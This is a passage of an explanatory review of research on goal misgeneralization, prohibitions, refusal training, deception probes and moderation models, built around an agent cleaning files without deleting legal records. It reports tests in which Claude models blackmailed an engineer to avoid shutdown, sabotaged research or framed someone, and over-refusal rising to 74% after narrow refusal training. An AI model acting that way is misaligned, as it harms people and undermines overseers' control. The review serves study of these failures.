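*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses how the risk of learning the wrong goal depends on the situations an agent meets in training. It compares an intended goal with a proxy goal. In most training situations, any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, so the reward can't teach the agent to prefer the intended one. In a distinguishing situation, an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short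 on the intended goal by more than some amount C. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the situations the agent meets in use.

Training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume only that it ends with a policy whose average score is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is at most ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly and, in use, falls short of the best score by more than βC. Training can end with such a policy because it loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most one point in each distinguishing one, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε.

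Suppose a company trains an agent to clear junk out of folders without deleting legal records. The agent scores 1 for a properly cleared folder and 0 if it deletes a legal record. The agent might learn a proxy goal instead, which is to delete every file that nobody has opened for a year. Only 1% of the training folders contain a legal record that has gone unopened that long, so an agent with the proxy goal averages 0.99, compared with 1 for a perfect agent. If training can end anywhere within 0.02 of the best score, it can end with the proxy goal. If the company then uses an agent with that goal on an archive where 80% of folders contain such a record, the agent's average falls to 0.20.

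A heavier penalty would help unless old legal records were too rare in training. If the penalty for deleting a legal record were 100 points instead of one, an agent with the proxy goal would lose one point per folder on average, so training that ended within 0.02 points of the best score could no longer produce that goal. But if only one training folder in 10,000 contained an old legal record, the average loss would be 0.01 points, and training could produce the proxy goal again.

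When α is zero, no penalty helps. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that have exactly the same best policies in every training situation. A training method that selects only for good performance in those situations may then produce a capable agent with either goal.

A few distinguishing situations can be enough to teach an agent the right goal. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, moving the coin in 2% of training levels prevented the failure in the earlier CoinRun experiments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level.

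### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an alternative based on regret, the difference between the agent's score in a situation and the best score any policy could get there. An algorithm called the adversary searches for the mix of situations in which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on that mix to reduce it. The aim is called minimax expected regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret the adversary can find.

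In the company's case, an agent with the proxy goal has an average regret of only 0.01 on the original training folders. An adversary would give it only folders containing old legal records, where its regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training ends within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of situations it meets in use. This is because a policy that is perfect everywhere has no regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero and the trained agent's regret is at most ε on every mix.

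The theorem covers only situations that the adversary can choose, and its basic form assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about them. If the agent can't tell a legal record from junk, some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee also falls short of "never", because with ε at 0.02 the agent may still have a 2% chance of deleting the legal record in any folder that contains one, or about 20 deletions in 1,000 such folders.

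An adversary that looked only for low scores would not work, because it would choose impossible situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this with mazes in which a simulated mouse had to reach some cheese. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The mouse seldom received a reward, so it learned almost nothing. Using regret instead avoids this problem, because regret is zero wherever nobody could do better.

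### Three maze tasks

To test the theory, they trained agents on three maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. The standard method drew mazes at random from a fixed mix.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
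| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using a key for each | Collect keys | About 10% |

When a smaller share of the training mazes distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes. In mazes that distinguished the goals, they were still competent, but they went to the corner or the dish, or gathered more keys than they could use.

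These thresholds won't carry over to other tasks, because they depend partly on how noticeable the proxy is. In the dish task, the network's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once. When the input represented the dish only once, standard training became fairly robust even with very few distinguishing mazes. Longer training also helped a little. With 0.1% distinguishing mazes, standard training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most adversarial methods did after 200 million.

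A perfect adversary is not available, so the researchers used two approximations. Prioritized level replay draws mazes from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimates for further training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the mazes it keeps, so one distinguishing maze can produce many similar ones.

Both require the best possible score in each maze. In one version, the researchers calculated it exactly, which is possible in a simple maze but rarely elsewhere. In the other, they used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in that maze.

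In the corner task, all the adversarial methods learned the intended goal when 1% of the mazes were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. But with estimated regret, it did worse than standard training on keys and chests. The distinguishing mazes in that task contain only three chests, and an agent seldom gets a high score in one by luck. Its best score so far is therefore well below the best possible score, so the estimated regret is too low and the adversary passes over the mazes that matter most.

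The adversaries also failed when the ordinary mix contained no distinguishing mazes, because they had none to keep or copy. ACCEL still succeeded if the researchers let its random changes turn ordinary mazes into distinguishing ones, for instance by moving the cheese. The researchers could do this because they knew what a distinguishing maze looked like. If the makers of a Felixer had never heard of quolls, they would not know to put one in a simulator.

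### When the reward is wrong in the rare cases

The guarantee also requires the reward to favour the intended goal in situations that distinguish it from other goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. In a maze, the reward program always has the cheese's location. When much of a protected class is unlabelled, the program has no information about which unlabelled items are protected.

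Suppose the company calculates the reward from its lawyers' marks, and the lawyers have marked only 5% of the legal records. A folder contains an old legal record without a mark. The program counts the record as junk, so an agent that deletes it receives 1 point and has no apparent regret, while an agent that spares it receives nothing and has an apparent regret of 1. An adversary looking for high regret will therefore seek out folders in which the agent spares an unmarked legal record, and the better it is at finding them, the more thoroughly training will teach the agent to delete such records.

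If the marked records look different from the unmarked ones, as contracts do from emails, the agent learns to spare only the kind that the lawyers marked. If they look the same, standard training teaches the agent to delete them all, since deletion earns the point 19 times out of 20. Minimax training does somewhat better, but not well. Sparing such a record has an apparent regret of 1 if it is unmarked, and deleting it has a regret of 1 if it is marked, so the agent minimizes its worst-case regret by deleting each record with a probability of one half.

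The company could instead base the reward on the probabilities that positive-unlabeled learning estimates. Checking a random sample of unmarked files would help with those estimates and also produce some correctly scored examples of the rare case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods might treat the goal as uncertain in rare situations and reward cautious behaviour there. Other researchers let the agent ask an expert for help.

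### Reweighting badly served groups

Image classifiers have a similar problem, which researchers call spurious correlation. In a standard test called Waterbirds, a classifier sorts pictures into water birds and land birds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a classifier that uses only the background is usually right. The two mismatched groups, water birds on land and land birds on water, correspond to distinguishing situations.

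If every training picture is labelled with its group, Group DRO can train the classifier to minimise its loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. This resembles minimax regret training, except that the groups are fixed in advance. Without group labels, other methods try to find the pictures the classifier does badly on. JTT ("just train twice") trains one classifier, then trains a second that gives more weight to the pictures the first got wrong.

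*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can work. Suppose the first classifier follows the background 98% of the time, and 500 of 10,000 pictures are mismatched. It gets 490 of the mismatched pictures wrong and 190 of the 9,500 matching ones. Mismatched pictures then make up 72% of its mistakes, although they are only 5% of the data. This assumes that the first classifier has learned the shortcut and makes few other errors.

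The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the group it handles worst. The figures below come from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces the last method in the table. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the rare group is blond men.

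| Method | Data that needs group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| JTT | Validation set | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| AFR, which retrains only the last layer | Validation set | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| CnC, which pulls together pictures of the same class with different backgrounds | Validation set | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 90.6% | 89.3% |
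| POTER | Validation set | 90.9% | 90.4% |

Ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds, which hid the problem almost completely. The best methods that don't need group labels on the training data now match Group DRO on these tests. But somebody still has to identify the groups in a validation set, and nobody can do that for a group they don't know about. A method from Garg and colleagues avoids even this requirement. It repeatedly splits each class into pictures the network classifies correctly and pictures it gets wrong, and keeps the split as part of the finished classifier. The "hard" branches ended up with 82% of the land birds on water.

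Selecting pictures by the classifier's mistakes also has a weakness that matters for prohibitions. These methods give extra weight to mislabelled pictures, which count as mistakes even when the classifier is right about them. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, worst-group accuracy fell to 52.2% for Group DRO and 52.9% for AFR. It fell only to 85.3% for POTER, which doesn't use the classifier's mistakes. POTER compares each training picture with correctly labelled validation pictures from the rare groups, and gives more weight to training pictures that resemble validation pictures of the same class.

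Wrong labels do more damage when they are concentrated in the rare groups. One method, KNN-RAD, corrects suspicious labels using similar pictures. As the share of wrong labels in the rare groups rose from 10% to 60%, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, presumably because most of the similar pictures were then mislabeled too. With 60% of those labels wrong, POTER still scored 78.3%.

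An unlabelled protected class is a more extreme case of the same problem. If only 5% of the company's legal records are marked and it counts unmarked files as junk, 95% of those records have the wrong label, well beyond the range that Jo and colleagues tested. POTER also relies on a clean validation set that includes every important group, and Jo and colleagues leave the case of a missing group as an open problem.

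### How earlier training shapes later goals

Many agents go through several stages of training, so which goal they end up with may depend on what they learned first. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this by training agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, while others had a second goal after 3 million steps. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it went to.

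The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent would prefer in 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither had brought any reward in the second stage.

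When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with learning the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the goal to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamonds a value of 5 each. A red cross then has a value of 5, so training on it in a second stage adds only 2.5 each to red and crosses. An agent trained on the red cross alone would give crosses a value of 5. Reversing the two stages would leave crosses at 5 and diamonds at 2.5, so the order matters when the goals share a feature. If they share none, all four features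 end up at 5 in either order.

The full model, which also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, had an average prediction error of 0.151. The error was 0.153 when the model left out the order of the stages, and 0.204 when it left out the first stage entirely. So what an agent had learned earlier mattered much more than the order in which it had learned it. The experiments used one kind of maze and one training run per agent, so they are weak evidence about more complex systems. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company that first rewards an agent for clearing space and only later penalises it for deleting legal records should check whether the agent still pursues the original goal.

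### When training selects a policy that fails elsewhere

Training can also make behaviour worse in situations that it doesn't include. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a small language model in which this would happen. They made two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions, identical except for a label at the top, "A" or "B". They then trained the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

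Next, the model received rewards only for correct answers to the A questions. It learned to answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions. It still had the ability to answer the B questions, since the questions were the same.

They also prove two results about an idealised version of this process, in which training changes only how often the model follows each of several fixed policies. Policies that earn less than the highest reward in training gradually disappear. Among those tied for the highest reward, whichever was more common at the start becomes even more common relative to the others. Suppose one policy never deletes legal records, while another spares them only in the kinds of folder that the company uses for training. Both earn full reward, so if the second is more common at the start, training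 increases its lead.

Adding newer examples may not solve this. In another experiment, each question was labelled with a year, and each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Rewarding correct answers for 2025 and then for 2026 improved the model's performance on each of those years, but its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as artificial, and the models had bad policies only because the researchers had put them there. The experiments show that rewarding good behaviour in one setting can select for bad behaviour in another, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

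## Do language models learn a prohibition better from examples or from a written rule?

The agents in mazes could learn their goal only from rewards, but anyone who deploys a large language model can also tell it what not to do. The company with 10,000 files could train a model on the 50 records its lawyers have marked, or write "Never delete a legal record" in the model's instructions. The written rule covers kinds of record that nobody has marked, provided the model can recognise them. Most research on the two approaches concerns chatbots, where the wrongful action is usually answering a request the model should refuse.

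### Refusals that spread

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model learns from examples of refusal. The model had to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same political topics. Before training, the model, a small open one called Qwen3-8B, refused only 9.5% of the requests it was meant to refuse.

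The researchers generated about 40,000 manipulative requests for training. Qwen3-8B wrote the refusals itself, following an added instruction to refuse, and a second model, WildGuard, checked that each response was a refusal. The first attempt failed for about a fifth of the requests. Dropping those requests might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried them with stronger instructions until only 79 failures remained.

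After training on these refusals alone, the model refused 85% of new manipulative requests. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmful requests also fell, from 26% to 0.14%, although all the training requests were about politics. But on XSTest, which includes 250 safe requests that merely sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program, its refusals rose from 2% to 74%. The drop in unsafe responses therefore doesn't show that the model learned to recognise harm in general, because a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous will also do well on tests made up of harmful requests.

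To teach a narrower boundary, the researchers generated pairs of requests on the same subject that differ only in what the user wants. One user might ask for a message that frightens pensioners away from the polls, while another asks what identification pensioners need to vote. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to a training set with about 32,000 refusals, and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

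| | Without harmless counterparts | With harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 507 (32.9%) | 64 (4.2%) |
| Manipulative requests not refused | 125 (8.1%) | 189 (12.3%) |

The harmless counterparts prevented 443 needless refusals but caused 64 more wrongful answers, an increase of half. This would probably be an improvement for a civics tutor, but it would be unacceptable if each wrongful answer did serious harm.

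These figures come from a different training run than the 74% on XSTest, so they don't show that pairs would fix that problem. Adding general harmless requests to the training set did reduce refusals on XSTest, to 15.2% with another model's answers and to 5.2% with Qwen3-8B's own answers to the same requests. The study covers one topic and mostly one model, and WildGuard both checked the training data and judged the refusals in the tests.

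### Why near misses teach more than clear cases

Examples that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless fit too many possible rules. If every harmful example is about elections and every harmless one is about cooking, then "refuse manipulation", "refuse politics" and "refuse anything that mentions voters" fit the data equally well. Adding a harmless question about voter registration rules out the last two. Similarly, a training maze with the cheese outside its usual corner rules out "go to the corner" as the goal.

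The advantage is easy to calculate when the rule is a single cut-off. Suppose we could score requests from 0 to 100 by how manipulative they are, and the model should refuse everything above some unknown score. With 99 examples scattered at random along the scale, the gap between the highest permitted example and the lowest forbidden one averages about two points. A single pair of examples two points apart, with the cut-off between them, locates it just as well.

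But somebody has to know roughly where the cut-off is to write that pair. Real boundaries also span many topics, and pairs about elections do little to help a model with medical advice. For a category that nobody has thought of, there will be no pairs. The people who write the pairs are also deciding where the boundary should be. López-Ávila and colleagues describe the line between manipulation and legitimate political information as a choice for whoever deploys the model rather than an objective fact.

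### Detectors trained on a handful of bad examples

Developers may have seen a forbidden behaviour only a few times, which is too few to show where the line between forbidden and allowed behaviour lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether so few examples are enough to build a useful detector. Their detectors are probes, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers hope that a model that is deceiving someone represents this internally, even if its output looks innocent.

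One task was to detect spam emails. The other was to detect lies by a language model that had answered a factual question correctly and then gave a false answer under pressure, for instance because the user's boss insisted on the wrong date. The probes trained on 1 to 10 examples of spam or lying, along with either an equal number of harmless examples or all the harmless examples available (1,750 emails or 340 honest answers).

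The extra harmless data raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for lies. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the gains shrank to zero for spam and 0.007 for lies. A spam email and an ordinary email also differ in topic, length and tone, so a probe trained on only those two could rely on any of these differences. A thousand ordinary emails show how much topic, length and tone vary among emails that aren't spam, much as background points show an ecologist which conditions are common in a region.

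The extra harmless data hurts detection when the ordinary data changes. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested the email probes on text messages, using a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate messages. The probes trained with extra harmless data caught about three percentage points less of the spam than the others, and about six points less when they had trained on 50 to 150 spam emails. They had presumably learned what ordinary emails look like, and ordinary text messages look somewhat different.

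When bad examples are scarce, a language model can also write more of them. Doubling the spam examples with generated emails helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Increasing them ten or twenty times made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. The probes seem to have started detecting the generator's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly identical.

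Anyone can check whether a generated email is spam, but it's much harder to check whether a generated example shows subtle deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that the deceptive model might be the only one able to write such examples.

The test sets also contained equal numbers of good and bad examples, but bad examples are much rarer in actual use. Suppose 100 runs in a million involve deception, and a probe catches 80 of them while flagging 1% of the honest runs. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The probe would be accurate enough to choose which runs a person should read, but not to block runs automatically.

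### Moderation models that read the policy

Many companies put a separate moderation model between the user and the chatbot to block harmful requests and answers. Most of these models learn a fixed list of categories. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to move into an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent or being noticed. Google's ShieldGemma model failed to flag the request. Its four categories were dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, so trespassing was an unknown class to it.

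Other moderation models receive the rule together with the text. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small model that takes an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question (such as whether the text promotes violence), and the text itself. The model scores both answers, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and flags the text if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. An operator can change the rule by changing the question, without further training.

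Researchers usually report F1 for such models. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really break the rule, with recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Three comparisons show how much a written policy achieves alone and how much depends on examples. The third model is Roblox Guard, which Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) built for the gaming platform Roblox and describe in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*.

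| Model and test | Starting point | F1 | Change | F1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSafe, on a test absent from its training | Its usual categories | 77.2% | Given the test's categories to read | 82.3% |
| Shieldstral, on a separately designed list of categories | Trained on public data | 61.1% | Near-miss examples added to training | 84.4% |
| Roblox Guard, on Roblox's own categories | Trained on public data | 20.3% | Examples written from Roblox's policy added to training | 79.6% |

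RSafe is the most direct test of whether a model can apply a written rule, because only the policy given to the model changed. It trained on only about 10,000 examples and reasons in writing about the policy before it gives a verdict. With its usual categories, it only matched LlamaGuard 3, a fixed-category model, so its advantage on this test came from the new policy. However, that policy was the same list of categories used to label the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on users being able to say what they want to prohibit.

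Shieldstral's gain came from training on near misses, which are texts that break one rule but not a closely related one. A language model made each text by rewriting a harmless one, and then wrote a question about each of the two rules. In one published example, the text encourages setting a place on fire while the people inside are asleep. It appears twice in training, once with a question whose answer is "yes" and once with one whose answer is "no". A model that only detects whether a text is harmful gets one of them wrong, so it has to learn to use the question.

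F1 combines precision and recall, so it can rise even when a model misses more violations. The near misses raised Shieldstral's recall from 46% to 95% but lowered its precision from 91% to 76%. Calvi and colleagues then blended the weights of several trained versions, which raised F1 further, to 88.7%. Precision recovered to 92%, but recall fell to 86%, so the blended model misses 14% of violations instead of 5%. Someone who cares mainly about wrongful actions might prefer the version with the lower F1.

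Shieldstral scored 91.3% on a final test written by different language models from those that wrote its training data. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is nearly seven times larger and reasons about the policy first, scored 94.1%. Of the test's 12 broad groups of categories, 10 had a loose counterpart in Shieldstral's training, but none of the detailed categories matched one to one.

Roblox's policy has 25 categories, including some that general safety data rarely covers, such as asking for donations and directing users to other platforms. To make training examples, one language model read the policy and wrote requests designed to break it, others answered the requests, and others labelled the results. Nandwana and colleagues present the finished model as able to adapt to new categories, but the added examples covered the same policy as the test. The model's score without them, 20.3%, is therefore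 better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar rules. LlamaGuard 3 scored 3.5%, while GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 66.3%. Applying an unfamiliar policy may therefore depend heavily on a model's existing knowledge.

These averages don't show how well models learn the rarest prohibitions. The Roblox test has 892 rule-breaking examples, but eight of its categories have fewer than ten each, and one has a single example.

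### How models mishandle "not"

People usually write prohibitions as negative sentences, which language models often handle badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a good answer to the second question. Models that answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second between 37% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. People rarely ask questions like these, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, so the rates may exaggerate how much difficulty models have with ordinary prohibitions.

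The model made more mistakes when it was more confident of the original answer. This is odd, because knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid. Psychological research suggests that people first recall "Madrid" and then use it to work out what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues examined and altered the internal computations of four open models and found that the word "not" instead weakens the components that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens those that represent the general category of cities, and boosts a favoured alternative, such as "Paris".

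The models thus don't use "Madrid" to decide what to exclude. If the support for "Madrid" is strong enough, they still give it as the answer after that support is weakened. A model also fails more often when its most probable alternative is the forbidden answer. Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures by training models to shift further from the original answer when they are more confident of it.

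Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested direct prohibitions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had to complete 2,500 prompts with one word, such as the capital of France, under an instruction not to use the most natural word. Let P₀ be the probability that the model would use the word without the instruction. The chance that it used the word anyway was roughly

1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76P₀)).

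The rate on the curve rises from about 5% for a word the model would never have used (P₀ = 0) to about 45% for one it was certain to use (P₀ = 1). The measured rates were similar, at 5% when P₀ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was 0.8 or more. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve.

Rana found that in most cases where a model used a word it had been told to avoid, the instruction had either made little difference or lowered the word's probability too little. A popular explanation for such failures is that naming the forbidden word makes the model more likely to use it. Rana found some support for this, since the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model failed, but it also did so in 13% of the prompts where the model succeeded. The successes and failures diverged only in the last six of the network's 28 layers. Among words the model had been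 very likely to use, the instruction cut the probability from 0.93 to 0.22 in successes, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 in failures.

If larger models and longer tasks follow the same pattern, a ban is weakest when the forbidden act is the obvious next step. An agent told to free disk space would be most likely to ignore "never delete a legal record" when old legal records are filling the disk. Rana's experiments cover only one small model and one-word answers, so they give a reason to test such cases but don't show how often an agent would break the ban.

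The wording of a rule matters too. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, phrasing the same requirement in several ways, and averaged the results over 11 models.

| Wording, where N is the number of words | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
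| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

Negation can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three best wordings are double negatives. All three contain the phrase "exactly N words". Zhan and colleagues also tried positive sentences on nine of the models. The original positive wording succeeded 54.9% of the time and the worst "avoid" wording 33.8%. A positive sentence that ended with the number succeeded only 36.7% of the time, so most of the drop occurred without any negative word.

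Different models also did poorly on different wordings, so the choice of wording could change which model ranked first. Zhan and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score on its worst wording as well as its average score. Testing a prohibition in only one wording is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will follow it when users or developers may phrase it differently.

### Training on reasons

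What a model learned in training can override a rule in its prompt, so developers also try to train the rule in. Anthropic did this after finding that its Claude models sometimes chose harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute these choices mainly to a gap in the training examples. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model acting as an agent with tools. The researchers think that in that unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about rogue AIs.

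They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 situations similar to the tests, in which the assistant always declined to do the harmful thing. This worked less well than they expected. They then changed the responses so that the assistant also discussed its ethics and values. To get these responses, they added an instruction to the prompt, for instance to oppose deception and respect established rules. They deleted it before training, so the model learned to respond as if the instruction were there.

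The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, good behaviour with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
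| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though it looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Finally, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

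Training on situations close to the tests had another drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models that weren't trained this way. This resembles goal misgeneralization. Such training also makes the test less useful, because a low score is then little evidence of how the model will behave in untested situations.

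Kutasov and colleagues also trained models more directly on written principles. They generated documents that discuss the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on these before briefly training it on ordinary conversations. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Documents taught the content of the constitution better than conversations containing the same information. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

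These results favour principles over bare demonstrations, but they don't fully separate the effect of rules from that of examples. The advice data consists of examples, and the rewriting step could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the documents work so well. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

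### Matching a rule's words to the world

A written rule can fail because its words cover less than they seem to. LlamaGuard 3 has a category for elections, but López-Ávila and colleagues note that it covers only false information about how elections work. A company that expected this category to protect against propaganda would be wrong. Two rules can also divide the same subject differently. Shieldstral's training categories sort sexual content by how explicit it is, while its test categories sort it by whether there was consent.

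A model given a detailed policy will still make mistakes in applying it. When Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with those of human experts, the model caught 90.4% of what the experts considered violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of everything else. Suppose an agent recognised legal records equally well, and 1,000 of the company's 10,000 files were legal records. It would delete about 96 of the records and needlessly spare about 840 other files.

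The rule might still work better than the 50 examples the lawyers marked if most of those are contracts, because a language model already has some idea that emails can be evidence in a lawsuit. But if a court has ordered the company to keep everything about one building project, no model can infer this from the words "legal record". Somebody at the company has to supply that fact, either as marked examples or as a more specific rule.

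Calvi et al., Nandwana et al. and Kutasov et al. all used written categories or principles to produce training examples. This is a promising way to get near misses where nobody has collected any, but the examples reflect how the generator interprets the rule. If the generator treats only contracts as legal records, it can write thousands of near misses about contracts and none about emails. A test set from the same generator would have the same gap, so the model could score perfectly and still delete emails that are legal records.

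The company's lawyers could reduce this risk by reading a few hundred generated cases before training begins. Wherever they disagree with the generator or each other, the rule is unclear, and they can correct its wording and the label. They should also list the kinds of record missing from the cases, because if there are no emails, for example, reading the cases can't reveal a problem with emails.

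## What should a system do when the evidence does not settle whether something is protected?

Even with a clear rule, an agent will find some files that it can't classify with certainty. It can delete such a file, keep it or ask somebody. The best choice depends on how likely the file is to be protected and how bad each mistake would be.

Let q be the chance that a file is a legal record. Deleting junk gains G, deleting a legal record loses L, and keeping the file gains and loses nothing. On average, deleting is worth

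(1 − q)G − qL,

which is above zero only if

q < G / (G + L).

This applies expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the orthodox theory of choice under uncertainty. The theory multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds the results, and recommends the option with the highest total. If L equals G, the agent should delete any file that is more likely to be junk than not. If L is 1,000 times G, it should delete a file only when the chance that the file is not junk is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

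### When the label frequency is unknown

The company's classifier gives each file a score, which is the chance that the file has a mark. This equals q times the label frequency c, which the data can't determine. If c could be anything from 0.05 to 0.5, then q is between 2 and 20 times the score. With a threshold of 0.1%, deleting the file is right throughout that range of c if the score is below 0.005%, and wrong throughout it if the score is above 0.05%. Between those two scores, the right choice depends on c.

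Suppose 4,000 files have a score of 0.02%. If c is 0.5, q is 0.04%, and deleting them all would destroy 1.6 legal records on average, for a net gain of about 2,400G. If c is 0.05, q is 0.4%, and deleting them all would destroy 16 records on average, for a net loss of about 12,000G. An agent that guards against the worst case keeps all 4,000 files, so it misses the net gain of about 2,400G if c is 0.5. An agent that weighs the two possibilities should delete the files only if it thinks there is less than a 17% chance that c is 0.05.

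Scores this low are also hard to verify. A score of 0.005% means one mark for every 20,000 similar files, but the company has only 10,000. In a group of 1,000 similar files, scores of 0.005% and 0.05% would both most likely produce no marks. An agent that relies on these scores alone could therefore justify deleting very few files.

To be cautious, the company should assume the lowest plausible c. The babysitter should assume the highest, because the babysitter's labels are on safe foods and a lower c makes a food look safer. For example, a food that scores 0.3 has a 60% chance of being safe if c is 0.5, but a 100% chance if c is 0.3.

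### Three readings of "never"

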